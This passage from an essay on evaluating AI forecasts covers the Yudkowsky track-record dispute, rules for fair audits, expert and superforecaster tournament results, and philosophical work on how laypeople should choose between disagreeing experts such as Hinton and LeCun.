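Leaving out dates can also make optimists look more accurate than they were. Reprinting Musk's 2024 post today without its date would make its failed prediction about 2025 look like one about 2027 that could still come true.

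### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published a critical review of the predictions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had recently written an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die, and Garfinkel thought many readers were accepting its conclusion because of who wrote it.

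Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone. But he also pointed to dramatic and seemingly overconfident claims from each stage of Yudkowsky's career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that this record at least offset Yudkowsky's years of thought, so Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

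Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked in the review itself, and later explained how he had found them. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and got the impression that Yudkowsky's record was worse than people realised. For the review, he picked the cases that came to mind first. He had wanted to say that these were the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage, but realised he couldn't defend this without a thorough count, which he didn't have time for. After readers objected, he said that he might drop one example and that his main conclusion needed more support.

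The admission was honest, but admitting that a sample is biased doesn't correct the bias. Suppose someone made a hundred predictions and got thirty wrong. A critic could list six of the failures and an admirer could list six of the successes, but neither list would help a reader estimate the 30% failure rate. Garfinkel's best answer is that some examples matter more than others. A failed prediction that resembles the present claim is relevant even if it isn't typical. When some readers compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay, Garfinkel replied that teenagers who write silly essays don't usually go on to found an organisation and spend years acting on them, and that this prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI now.

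Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the review of Yudkowsky's record went much too far. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground in a difficult field will have a mixed record, and that most other researchers avoid such reviews only because they never made big claims, so judging people this way rewards those who say little. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that such a thinker is useful mainly for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter less. He also pointed out that the community around them had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade.

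Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker, or the first to see a danger, doesn't make someone good at estimating its probability, and it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. A pioneer may even be early because he needs less evidence than other people to be convinced.

Ngo is right that a simple count of hits and misses punishes originality, but a score based on probabilities need not do so. Suppose a thinker proposes ten bold ideas, two of which turn out to be true, and her colleagues gave each idea a 1% chance. If she gave each a 20% chance, her average Brier score is 0.16 and theirs is 0.196. Lower is better, so she beats them even though eight of her ideas were wrong. If she gave each a 90% chance, her score is 0.65. Nearly all of that damage comes not from proposing bold ideas but from overconfidence, which Garfinkel complained about and Ngo conceded was a fault.

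Ngo's point that the community has moved towards Yudkowsky is weaker. People may have moved because events supported him, or because they were deferring to him, which was Garfinkel's complaint.

### What a fair audit would require

Taken together, these cases suggest some rules for judging anybody's record:

1. Choose the predictions by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as every dated forecast in a person's books and interviews between two given years.
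2. Use the original wording, with its date and its hedges. For Hinton, this means including "it might be ten".
3. Before grading, write down what would count as a hit. Where the wording allows several readings, give a verdict on each, as with Amodei's "the code".
4. Score claims about what AI can do separately from claims about reliability, jobs or money.
5. Treat a revised forecast as a new one and keep the old one in the record.
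6. Compare the person with others who answered the same question at the same time, so that safe predictions earn little credit.
7. Let someone with no stake in the result do the grading, and publish the reasons.

No audit in this section follows all seven rules, but some follow several. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three claims on track, one clearly wrong and four still undecided. It states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it hard for the grader to explain away an awkward result later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked many people the same questions before the year began, which supplies the comparison in the sixth rule. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.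 *AI 2027* also overestimated this score, but that is a smaller fault because the survey respondents did too.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report publishes its grading rules and keeps its failures on record, which most commentators don't do. But it grades its own predictions, and the hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions don't come with probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if informed people had given each prediction a 25% chance, but poor if they had given each a 75% chance.

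An audit should also look at the reasoning behind a forecast. In the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quotes a review of researcher Ajeya Cotra's influential model of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that the efficiency of AI methods would improve by about 30% a year, and the reviewer puts the real figure at 200%. Scoring the model part by part would show some impressive hits, but that error and a few smaller ones in the same direction made the final date inaccurate.

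Even a careful audit of many past predictions may give less evidence of a forecaster's skill than their number suggests. Someone with an even chance of being right on each of 20 independent predictions would still get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Predictions about AI are also rarely independent. If progress is fast for two years, an optimist's forecasts about coding, mathematics and revenue will tend to come true together, while a sceptic's will tend to fail together. Twenty correct predictions may therefore amount to being right once about the speed of progress.

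## Do credentials predict who forecasts AI correctly?

Hardly anyone has made enough checkable predictions about AI to be judged by their record, so people usually go by credentials, such as a professorship or a senior job at an AI company. These show that someone knows a lot about AI. It is less clear that they also show the person can predict what AI will do in three years, and research on experts in other fields gives reasons to doubt it.

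### Experts in other fields

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed completely about where the Cold War was heading. As Harford recounts in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, Tetlock collected checkable political and economic forecasts, then waited to see which came true. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) became famous for finding that the experts were no more accurate than a dart-throwing chimpanzee.

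Tetlock's 284 experts, who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, forecast better than a group of undergraduates. But they were hardly more accurate about their own specialities than about other people's, and simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, beat nearly all of them. So some knowledge helped, but knowing more than a careful newspaper reader might know added very little.

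Tetlock found that experts whom journalists often consulted were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Fame may not have caused this. Producers prefer guests with one big idea and no doubts, and experts who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than those who combined several and changed their minds. The AI experts best known to the public have been selected in the same way.

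In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who was best. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their peers' ratings of them was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was at least 0.67 in each of the five groups. But these ratings were poor predictors of how people actually performed.

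So people in a field, including its leading experts, can firmly agree on who the leading experts are and still be wrong about whose answers to trust. Everyone in the workshops was already an expert, so the result doesn't show that expertise is worthless. Height matters a great deal for getting into professional basketball, but it predicts little about which professionals play best. Credentials may similarly separate people who know something from people who know nothing, without ranking the first group.

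### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts do have remarkable judgement. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting confident people's mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Picking stocks gives plenty of feedback, but prices are too irregular for anyone to learn much from it.

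Some questions about AI come close to meeting both conditions. When engineers train a larger version of a model on more data, its errors in predicting the next word fall quite smoothly, and small trial runs give results within days. Someone who has done this for years can probably predict the next run's results well.

The conditions are harder to meet for questions about what a model can do at work. A user finds out quickly whether a program runs, but because models' abilities are jagged, success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on a similar one. Prompt feedback can also omit important information. The programmers in METR's trial saw every task finish but not how long it would have taken without AI, and they thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

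Next year's benchmark scores are somewhere in between, since trends often continue but forecasters get only one result a year to learn from. The date of AGI meets neither condition. Forecasters have had no practice predicting it and will get no feedback until it arrives.

### Three kinds of competence

The phrase "AI expert" covers at least three skills: explaining how a system works, judging what it can do now, and forecasting what its successors will do. A doctorate or research prize is good evidence of the first. It is weaker evidence of the second, which depends more on having tested recent models. A clever user with no degree may be a better judge of these models than a professor who rarely uses them. Yann LeCun knew as well as anyone how neural networks learn when he forecast that no text-only model would ever learn what happens to an object on a moving table.

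Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that superior performance in one domain transfers very little to others. For example, the ability to escape checkmate is unrelated to the ability to detect fraud. Explaining AI and forecasting it at least share a subject, but *AIA Forecaster* (2025) concludes from the forecasting literature that experts often forecast poorly even in their own field. It adds that superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily transfer between domains either.

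Good forecasting doesn't seem to require specialist credentials. Harford reports that on ForecastBench, a test with new questions about many subjects, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the average person scored 62.8. The best specialised AI forecasters, which have no professional standing, scored 68.8. But some of the questions are about things like chess players' ratings, so the scores don't show how well anyone would predict AI.

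The second and third skills overlap, because people who are out of date about the present start their forecasts from the wrong place. AI Digest told participants in its survey about 2025, which Epoch AI analysed, that the annualised revenue of three AI companies was $4.7 billion. That figure was several months old, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that starting from the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, even under the more optimistic of the usual growth assumptions. The old figure therefore explains less than a quarter of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

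### Early predictions of AGI

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, was an early attempt to compare experts' predictions about AI with laypeople's. It used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put the arrival roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' dates were much like the laypeople's.

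People still quote this comparison of expert and lay predictions as proof that AI experts know no more than the public about timelines, but it is now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts, a research group, later reported an error in the analysis. Also, nobody could yet check most of the predicted dates, so the comparison could show that experts and laypeople agreed but not which group was more accurate.

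### The tournament of 2022

Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were subject experts, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and finally debated them in mixed groups. The institute offered prizes for accuracy.

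"Superforecaster" is a credential too, although people earn it through results. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at about 1.5% of the volunteers in forecasting tournaments, and notes that tournament questions are much narrower and clearer than most real problems. Superforecasters usually forecast events such as elections and recessions, so it was unclear whether they would also do well on AI.

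By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* includes four results on AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
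| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated scores on MATH and other benchmarks. The results fell in "the far right tail" of their forecasts, meaning the forecasters had thought scores that high very unlikely.

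The experts' AI forecasts were more than twice as accurate as the superforecasters', but this may be because the experts expected faster technological progress in general, and AI did move fast, rather than because they knew more about AI. They also expected faster progress on the tournament's climate technology questions, where progress was slow and their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

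If specialists generally expect more of a technology than generalists do, the same enthusiasm that made their climate forecasts less accurate could explain why their AI forecasts were better. The AI experts may also have understood something that the superforecasters missed, and a handful of questions is too few to tell which explanation is right. A fairer test would include AI questions on which progress was disappointing.

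Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. This fits the basketball comparison, since people with either credential beat people with neither. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue.

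The questions favored those rules, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have been a terrible way to forecast AI benchmarks. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group did. The median forecast of a large group is probably a better guide to next year's benchmark scores than the forecast of its most distinguished member.

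Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist and co-wrote the book that made superforecasters famous. He had some reason to hope they would win, so the institute's finding that they didn't is more credible.

### The current panel

In November and December 2025, the institute asked its current panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. Later sets of problems may be harder, but the forecasts were for the best score, so the result can't now be lower than 33%.

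The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the institute's post that the relevant set has 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would mean solving about two. Earlier models had each solved only one problem but had together solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total solved by any model. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts still made a mistake, partly because they should have allowed for lucky runs when forecasting the best score among many models.

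Todd, a panelist who had forecast 23%, reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%. He may be using a different set of problems, but both scores are far above the median forecast.

The 80% time horizon question is still open, although the Mythos result in May came close to the forecasts for the end of 2026. The record had doubled since the survey opened in April, but METR adds models in batches, so this doesn't mean that AI's abilities doubled in three weeks. For the experts' median of 3.4 hours to be right, the record could rise by only about 10% in the nearly eight months that remained. Todd forecast six hours, which he says is on track. He is best known for co-founding 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, and not for AI research.

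On this question the superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts did, the reverse of 2022. They also expected an eight-hour horizon two years earlier. They may have learned from their mistakes, since they habitually check their own forecasts. On most other questions where the panel's two groups disagree, the experts still expect more progress.

Forecasters have underestimated revenue as well as test scores, so the errors can't all come from companies training models to pass tests. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

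Experience seems to have mattered little in the survey about 2025. AI Digest recruited its 421 volunteer participants mainly through social media and a newsletter. About 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, but only about 15% had done so for more than five years. Their median forecasts were still very close to the results on some benchmarks. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They did worse on Cybench, a test of computer hacking, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

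Juniors were forecasting one year ahead instead of the 2022 experts' three, and many already knew that OpenAI's o3 had made a big jump on two of the tests, so it would be unfair to conclude that juniors forecast better. Within the group, people who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected this later. So even a good forecast of next year's scores was weak evidence that a person's long-term view was right.

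### Researchers and mathematics

The clearest case of highly credentialed people forecasting AI badly may be in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may take years to confirm the proof, but if it is correct, the median estimate was about 28 years too late.

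These researchers were experts in machine learning, not mathematics, and the question required some knowledge of both. A median of 2054 also allows a decent chance of early success. But their forecast was much later than that of the institute's panel, whose median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

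Schmidt's success doesn't show that executives forecast better than scientists, because Todd chose him because he had been right. AI Impacts didn't choose the researchers it surveyed that way, so its survey is better evidence.

### What insiders know

People at AI companies often use a model months before the public hears about it. They also know how much computing power their employer has bought and which methods worked in small trials. Even prize-winning professors outside the companies lack this evidence. That may help explain why, in Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of AI experts, superforecasters or the public.

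But insiders' advantage should shrink for longer forecasts. Having seen next spring's model helps a great deal in predicting that spring's benchmark scores, but very little in predicting the state of AI in 2040. Insiders' forecasts therefore deserve extra weight over months, but not much over decades. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, so it provides no evidence about longer forecasts.

Insiders also have something to sell. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". An executive can be honest in a private forecast and still publicise only the exciting parts. Outsiders can't correct for this by checking the evidence, which is confidential.

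In experiments, people give information more weight when they believe it is secret. A common argument against trusting insiders is that superforecasters were supposedly 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts who could read classified documents. The comparison is weak because nobody knows how many of the analysts were forecasting outside their speciality or treating the exercise as a game. It doesn't show that inside information is useless to intelligence analysts or AI researchers.

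Insiders could settle much of this question by giving probabilities, before each model release, for the scores that outsiders will later measure. If the insiders' forecasts were more accurate than those of a panel of informed outsiders over several releases, that record would be a better reason to believe them than their job titles.

### From benchmarks to the long term

The tournament's AI results are about four benchmarks, and the outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them. On the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. These figures are likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a result is on one hypothesis than on its rival, treating each group's forecasts as a hypothesis. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to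 about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI. If all four outcomes reflected one event, the rapid improvement of language models, the combined ratio is between 2 and 4.

No study here compares more eminent AI researchers with less eminent ones. The tournament's "domain experts" include professors and think-tank staff, and its results can't show whether a famous prize-winner forecasts better than a competent doctoral student. Burgman and Tetlock give some reason to expect little difference, but they studied other fields.

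The forecasts also cover shorter periods than those that matter most in public debate. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. That is an impressive lead, but forecasts of AGI often look decades ahead.

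The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge people's long-term views, but the correlations between the two were all close to zero. The most accurate participants in the tournament weren't consistently more or less worried about human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100 than the least accurate. Citing a forecaster's good record of predicting benchmark results to support their estimate of the risk from AI therefore assumes a link that the best available data don't show.

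*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted in October 2026, goes further, arguing that estimates of existential risk, unlike most numerical forecasts, don't come from any validated method, and that a number makes a guess look more rigorous than it is. Narayanan isn't against forecasting, and he advises the institute's current panel. The essay's objection applies equally to a sceptic's estimate of 0.01%. It is weaker against forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because people can extrapolate trends and check the result within a year or two.

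The tournament's next group of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts, who gave it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the result will favour the superforecasters only slightly (99% to 91%, or about 1.09 to 1), because both groups expected that outcome.

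## How can a non-expert choose between experts who disagree?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. People often call the award the Nobel Prize of computing (The Siasat Daily, *Most of today’s AI will never lead to true human intelligence*). According to a press article quoted by New Savanna (2026), Hinton and Bengio warned soon after ChatGPT came out that AI was growing too powerful and could threaten humanity's future. LeCun called this absurd. He is just as dismissive of the faith in language models, saying that the entire industry has been "L.L.M.-pilled".

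LeCun and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, so a reader can't use the prize to decide which of them to believe. LeCun could also be right about the limits of language models and wrong about the danger of AI, because another method might produce the dangerous system.

In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He listed five sources of evidence:

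1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals by third parties, including credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

### Credentials and track records

Goldman counts a credential as a kind of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the institutions consider basic. The Turing Award shows that other computer scientists thought deep learning worked and that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had done much to make it work, but it wasn't given for predicting what AI would do next. Hinton's later Nobel Prize was also for work on neural networks, so it adds little evidence about his judgement of the future.

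Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Only someone with the right training can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that she has special knowledge, even if the layperson lacks it. But by the time everyone can see whether AGI has arrived, that evidence will come too late to help anyone choose between Hinton and LeCun. Both have made well-known wrong predictions on smaller questions, Hinton about radiologists and LeCun about the object on the table.

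They also share their greatest success. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post about how far to defer to the three prizewinners, notes that they kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the field made very little progress. According to the post, they deserve some credit for this, but less than one might expect, because they chose neural networks for the wrong reason, their resemblance to the brain. One reader objected that they wanted to imitate the brain because of what brains can do. That seems a sensible reason to pursue neural networks, even if the networks turned out to work differently from brains.

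The post also says that the three had written only one big paper between them in the previous five years and, like nearly everyone else, hadn't foreseen how fast AI would improve. It concludes that their views on the risk from AI deserve more weight than most people's, but that any single expert deserves less weight on this subject than on most others. The post's author thinks a friend who changed his mind because of Hinton's warning alone changed it too much. The advice is reasonable, but it gives Hinton and LeCun about the same weight.

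### Arguments that outsiders can only partly check

In ZDNET's interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun explained why he gave up on systems that learn by predicting every detail of a video. He said a language model can assign a probability to each word in the dictionary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. Most readers can follow this but can't judge whether it is true, or whether it matters. Hinton's main reason for worry is no easier to assess. According to a comment on *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he became concerned about superintelligence while designing a more brain-like way to train networks, when he realised that backpropagation, the standard method, would be better than anything inspired by the brain.

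Goldman suggests that laypeople can still learn something from how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more about the subject, even if the listener can't assess the answers. He warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much.

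By this measure, LeCun's interview counts both for and against him. He named a belief about video that he had held until about two years earlier, and said which experimental results had changed his mind. People who are only defending a position seldom volunteer this. But he also told ZDNET that engineers might well build fully self-driving cars without common sense if they put in enough special-purpose work. In November 2026 he cited the absence of such cars as evidence against superintelligence. The two statements are consistent, because a superintelligence ought to be able to drive even if a lesser system could also learn to. But together they mean that the arrival of these cars would do little to change LeCun's mind, and a listener can notice that without knowing any machine learning.

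None of this works if the expert gives only a conclusion. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, criticizes a report in which the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. Dozens of news outlets repeated the figure. McKinsey cited a "proprietary database" and the experience of more than 100 unnamed experts, so nobody outside the firm could check the work.

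Boyd argues that people often recognise experts by the reasons they give and how they deal with criticism. Without reasons, an expert's warning looks much like that of the film director James Cameron, who said of AI, "I warned you guys in 1984", the year his film *The Terminator* came out. Boyd also complains that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave no reasons when he put the chance of catastrophe soon after human-level AI at around 50/50. This may be unfair, because a sentence in a news story leaves out any reasons the speaker gave elsewhere. Goldman notes that the public often gets only a shortened, second-hand version of an expert's case. It is worth looking for the original before deciding that someone has no argument.

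*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to this approach, accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but argues that assessing the experts won't reliably give them a better-justified opinion either. That looks right so far for the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. AI is a little unusual, though, because anyone can try the systems, whereas a layperson can't test a theory of particle physics. She can check whether a chatbot does her own job well, as long as she remembers that its abilities are uneven and that next year's version may differ.

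### When more experts add more evidence

Two of the three prizewinners are worried and one isn't, so it is tempting to go with the majority. Goldman shows why a head count can mislead. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their combined opinion is

[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, and H is false)].

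The left-hand fraction is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y adds. If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the right-hand fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. The extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. This makes them as reliable as he is, but hearing from a thousand of them is no better than hearing from him.

The difference can be huge. Suppose that an expert would believe H with a probability of 60% if it were true and 30% if it were false, which gives a ratio of 2. Ten such experts who reached their opinions independently would give a ratio of 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. Now suppose that the other nine are influenced by the first, and that each would agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. Each then multiplies the ratio by only 1.125, and all ten together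 give about 5.8. (The percentages are invented.)

Y can add evidence even after hearing X's reasons, if she looks for flaws that X missed and agrees only after finding none. The value of her agreement as evidence depends on whether she would have noticed if X had been wrong.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have influenced each other for decades. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. LeCun's dissent shows that this background doesn't guarantee agreement with Hinton, so Bengio's agreement probably adds some evidence for Hinton's view. But it is hard to say how much, and a two-to-one majority among people who know each other this well is weak evidence.

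Open letters have the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. People who sign such a statement usually know who else is signing, and nobody counts those who refuse. The statement is also broad enough that someone who puts the risk at 2% and expects AGI in 2080 could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50% and expects AGI in 2030.

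The letter was still good evidence against a common criticism of the time, that hardly any experts in modern machine learning took the danger seriously. A few signatures from leading researchers were enough to refute this criticism, and later signatures added little to the case.

Surveys are better, because they include people who disagree and respondents answer separately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey by AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%, so a large minority of his colleagues are far more worried than he is. But most of those who answered the AAAI's question about scaling shared his doubts about language models. The respondents in these surveys also read many of the same papers and attend the same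 conferences. Goldman observes that people in one field are often influenced by the same third expert even if they never influence each other, so a thousand survey answers are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions would be.

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who dislike each other, are a better example of independent agreement. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022), Marcus complained that he had already said nearly everything in LeCun's interview. LeCun had even compared deep learning to a ladder that can't reach the moon, an image Marcus had used in *The New Yorker* in 2012. Still, Marcus thinks LeCun probably reached these conclusions honestly, after seeing current systems fail, and doesn't accuse him of plagiarism.

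If LeCun and Marcus do agree, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two friends. LeCun had dismissed Marcus's 2018 paper on the limits of deep learning as "mostly wrong", so he clearly wasn't following Marcus. But their views aren't fully independent, because both men saw the same early models fail and might have read too much into those failures for the same reason.

### Who is trespassing?

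Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and found it didn't work. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this "epistemic trespassing" (Ballantyne, 2018). A trespasser has the evidence and skills to make good judgements in one field but passes judgement in another, where she lacks one or both.

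Trespassing is easy to spot when a chemist talks about cancer, but harder to spot with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which involves geology, climatology and several other sciences. When human-level AI will arrive is also a hybridized question, because it depends on how machine learning will improve, what human intelligence consists of, and how much companies can afford to spend. Hardly anyone is an expert on all three, so nearly everyone who gives a confident date is trespassing on at least one of them.

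LeCun treated the question as one for computer scientists when he told ZDNET that Marcus was a psychologist, not an AI person, and had "never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI". Marcus sent the website a list of five peer-reviewed papers, which it added to the article. Two had appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and one in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine. LeCun's claim was false, though he might call one of the five papers psychology. Marcus also says he wrote many of his AI articles with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist in LeCun's department at New York University.

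LeCun also said that Marcus had never contributed anything to AI. A list of papers can't settle that, because it depends on how much one thinks the papers are worth. If LeCun had been right on both counts, Marcus's opinion would deserve less weight on how to train a neural network, but it would still deserve some weight on how people reason and learn, which is half of any comparison between AI and people. LeCun himself praised Marcus's work in experimental psychology.

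In the same interview, LeCun made a claim about psychology that he admitted many psychologists and cognitive scientists would find unorthodox. He said that people learn mostly by observing the world and less by acting in it. His proposed replacement for language models relies on this idea. By the standard he applied to Marcus, LeCun was also speaking outside his field.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has no relevant evidence, that her own field's evidence is conclusive, and that her skills transfer. He thinks people can seldom justify any of them. Skills do transfer sometimes. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. But the boys were applying the same principle to a very similar task. LeCun's knowledge of neural networks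 would help him understand babies if babies learn in much the same way as the networks do, which is one of the things the experts disagree about.

Ballantyne recommends that most experts who trespass on another field either learn it properly or be less confident. An expert can also make a conditional claim. Hinton could have said that if reading scans was most of a radiologist's job, hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. People who knew what radiologists do could then have judged whether reading scans was most of the job.

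Some critics think this advice goes too far. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The worry is justified, since LeCun's remark shows how an expert can define a field so that it excludes a critic. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but must also know how and to whom to defer. A layperson can partly check this. An outsider who describes the specialists' views and explains why she disagrees is more trustworthy than one who never mentions them.

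### What AI experts know about AI safety

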